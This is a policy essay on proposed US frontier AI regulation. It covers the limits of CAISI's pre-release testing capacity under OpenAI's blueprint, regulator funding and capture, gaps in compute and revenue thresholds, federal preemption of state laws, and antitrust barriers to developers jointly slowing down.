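In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would greatly expand CAISI's role. Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

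Khan's main criticism is that this test binds developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. If CAISI had two teams that each needed four weeks per model, it could test 26 models a year. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or roughly 57 new ones a year. CAISI would test fewer than half of them, and developers could lawfully release the rest untested.

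Averages understate the shortfall in testing because developers tend to answer a rival's launch with their own, so models arrive in clusters. If five models came in together with a four-week deadline, three would go untested even in a quiet year. A developer that feared the result could also wait for a busy month to submit its model.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension, instead of automatic permission, when CAISI misses the deadline. I expect this would give developers waiting for tests a good reason to lobby for more testers. The extension needs a limit because an administration could otherwise keep CAISI short of testers to delay a company it disliked.

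Deadlines can also lower the quality of the reviews an agency finishes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for drug reviews since the 1990s. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than those approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the data.

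Under OpenAI's plan, even a completed test could not block a release. Khan thinks publicity and later liability can work in place of a veto for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because neither can undo one. She also grants that the plan keeps a single government office from acting as a censor, which is a fair reason to hesitate over a veto.

### Money, pay and industry influence

Khan estimates that the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. Hiring is most of the difficulty, because running tests takes far less computing power than training a model. CAISI would also need secure facilities for classified work on weapons and cyberattacks.

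In June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

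Charging developers fees would spare the regulator a yearly fight over its budget. If five developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion. New York has put its AI oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their own supervision. The law should fix the fee in advance, because the regulator would have a reason to please developers if they paid per approval or could bargain over the amount.

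Ordinary federal salaries max out just under $200,000, and a senior AI researcher can earn several times that at a frontier developer. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI the hiring powers that Congress created for the CHIPS semiconductor program. Khan points out that those powers speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap. Congress already lets several bank regulators set their own pay scales. ARI suggests using the special pay authority of a national laboratory.

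Many recruits will come from the developers and want to go back. The evidence on whether this makes officials lenient is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the agency had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough let them show their skill.

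ARI proposes rotating examination teams and restricting moves between examiners and the developers they examine. A short ban on examiners joining a company they have just examined seems sensible, but barring them from the whole industry for several years would deter the people CAISI most needs.

Industry can also shape the tests. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks CAISI to work with developers on how to measure recursive self-improvement, using figures the developers supply. Khan calls this the most durable point of leverage in the plan, because a strict law does little if the companies have helped decide what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

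Dean Ball's doubt that a central regulator could keep up is harder to answer. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons before they bind anyone, which can take years. Those steps also make it harder for a company to get a rule changed quietly, so cutting them to speed up the regulator may make it easier to capture. The government would at least save some time by doing the testing itself. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier developers, it could examine them directly instead of waiting for an industry of certified private examiners to grow. ARI would have the government permanently do some of the examinations so that officials don't lose the skill.

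### Which developers escape the thresholds?

A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (learned numbers) that the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces, or tokens, in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the EU's. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built on V3 with comparatively little extra training. In DeepSeek's own tests R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, in mathematics and coding.

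A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after a little over two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25. A fixed threshold would also cover many large models that are no longer near the frontier. In the EU, the Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

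Revenue thresholds also miss well-funded developers with little revenue. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up without a product, at $32 billion. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would require it to report incidents but not to publish a safety framework, since its revenue would be below $500 million. Baker Botts report that Anthropic's June framework would also cover developers spending over $1 billion a year on AI research. ARI's test of $100 million in training costs would cover such a company sooner.

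Another gap is in the coverage of **internal models**. OpenAI's blueprint requires a test before public release and incident reports about deployed models. The prototype in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so the testing requirement would not have applied to it, and the reporting requirement might not have either. The blueprint does ask for periodic outside assessments of powerful internal models, but these depend on a pool of certified assessors that doesn't exist yet.

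Khan notes that a duty to report incidents achieves little for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. Someone else may also have changed the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that does only this generally doesn't take on those duties.

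**Foreign developers** fall under the state laws, according to Mondaq, if users in California, New York or Illinois can access their models. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were elsewhere, so a state law can stand even if it affects companies outside the state. But a fine means little to a company with no American staff, assets or paying customers. The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, which at least gives officials someone to contact.

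### Washington and the states

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone, so the administration has tried less direct methods.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes federal efforts to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The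 privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

None of this had produced a court ruling on preemption by late November, but pressure on states can work without one. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In November the Justice Department folded its AI task force into a new one on "super intelligence", which will coordinate the department's civil suits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

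Congress could settle the matter, and the proposals before it differ mainly in whether a state may be stricter.

| Proposal | What it would displace | Could a state go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | State laws on how developers build models, for three years | Not on that subject |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Not in those areas |
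| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November | State laws weaker than the federal one | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | State laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Not on those risks |
| ARI's blueprint | Nothing, but federal compliance would satisfy equal or weaker state duties | Yes |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably block the independent testing and broader incident reports that California's November report recommended. A state shutdown power might survive because it does not obviously fall in any of the three areas. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers.

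Trahan's "floor preemption" gets complicated when a state law is stricter than federal law in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose federal law required developers to report a long list of incidents within 72 hours, and a state required reports on a shorter list within 24 hours. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the federal statute should specify which.

#### One rule or fifty?

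The industry argues for one rule on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, but only three states have frontier safety laws, and Mondaq considers those laws similar enough for one compliance program to cover all three.

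A better argument for national rules is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Fiefia accepts this. At a panel on 1 December, he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep subjects like deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still objected to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the same event, Alan Butler of EPIC argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

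Sweeping preemption now would be badly timed because Congress can override state laws in a day, while CAISI needs years to develop its tests and hire people. Khan warns of a gap in which the state law is gone and the federal system can't yet function. An easy fix would be to let preemption begin only when an independent body certifies that the federal regulator is doing the equivalent work. States can also act when the federal regulator doesn't. In the same months that CAISI published nothing on the models it tested, California investigated OpenAI and then sued it.

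The midterm elections have made a federal minimum standard more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. But their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and the president can veto the bill.

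### Rivals outside the standard

A developer that a standard doesn't cover can take customers from covered developers and lead them to be less careful. Something similar happened in American mortgage lending after 2004, when a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory loans. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that the exempt banks then offered more loans with risky terms. Where those banks had a large share of the market, lenders still under the state laws moved toward riskier loans too.

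The effect of a safety standard depends on how far the covered developers are ahead of uncovered rivals. A developer with a six-month lead loses little by spending two weeks on a safety test, but one with a one-week lead may lose it and will press officials for an exemption. A standard is therefore easier to sustain when it covers every developer near the frontier, even if it leaves out companies further back.

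Governments can slow foreign rivals down by restricting the chips they train on, but this doesn't make those rivals test their models. The United States has also not restricted chips consistently. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad.

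Public purchasing is a milder tool. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. Khan likes this because the government already has the authority to choose what it buys, but she warns that it could leave agencies with only a few large American suppliers.

### May developers agree to slow down?

If every frontier developer would prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. American competition law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between OpenAI and Google to hold back their next models for three months would limit what customers can buy.

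A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Government encouragement is also weak protection. In 1940 the Court held that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity for propping up gasoline prices. These rulings matter for the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts. They would matter more for the safety pact that three state legislators proposed in September if that pact covered release dates.

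Antitrust concerns about safety agreements have some basis. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement so that none of them has to spend more to exceed it.

In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. Khan describes this as a request for an antitrust safe harbor. She finds good precedent for sharing facts about a cyberattack but much less for sharing methods and practices, which can lead to developers coordinating when they release models. A narrow exemption could cover warnings and test methods, but any agreement on release timing would need public approval and an expiry date.

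Developers can take some steps without an exemption from competition law. Each can pause on its own and announce the pause, and companies can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. If Congress then requires a delay, they can comply without any agreement among themselves.
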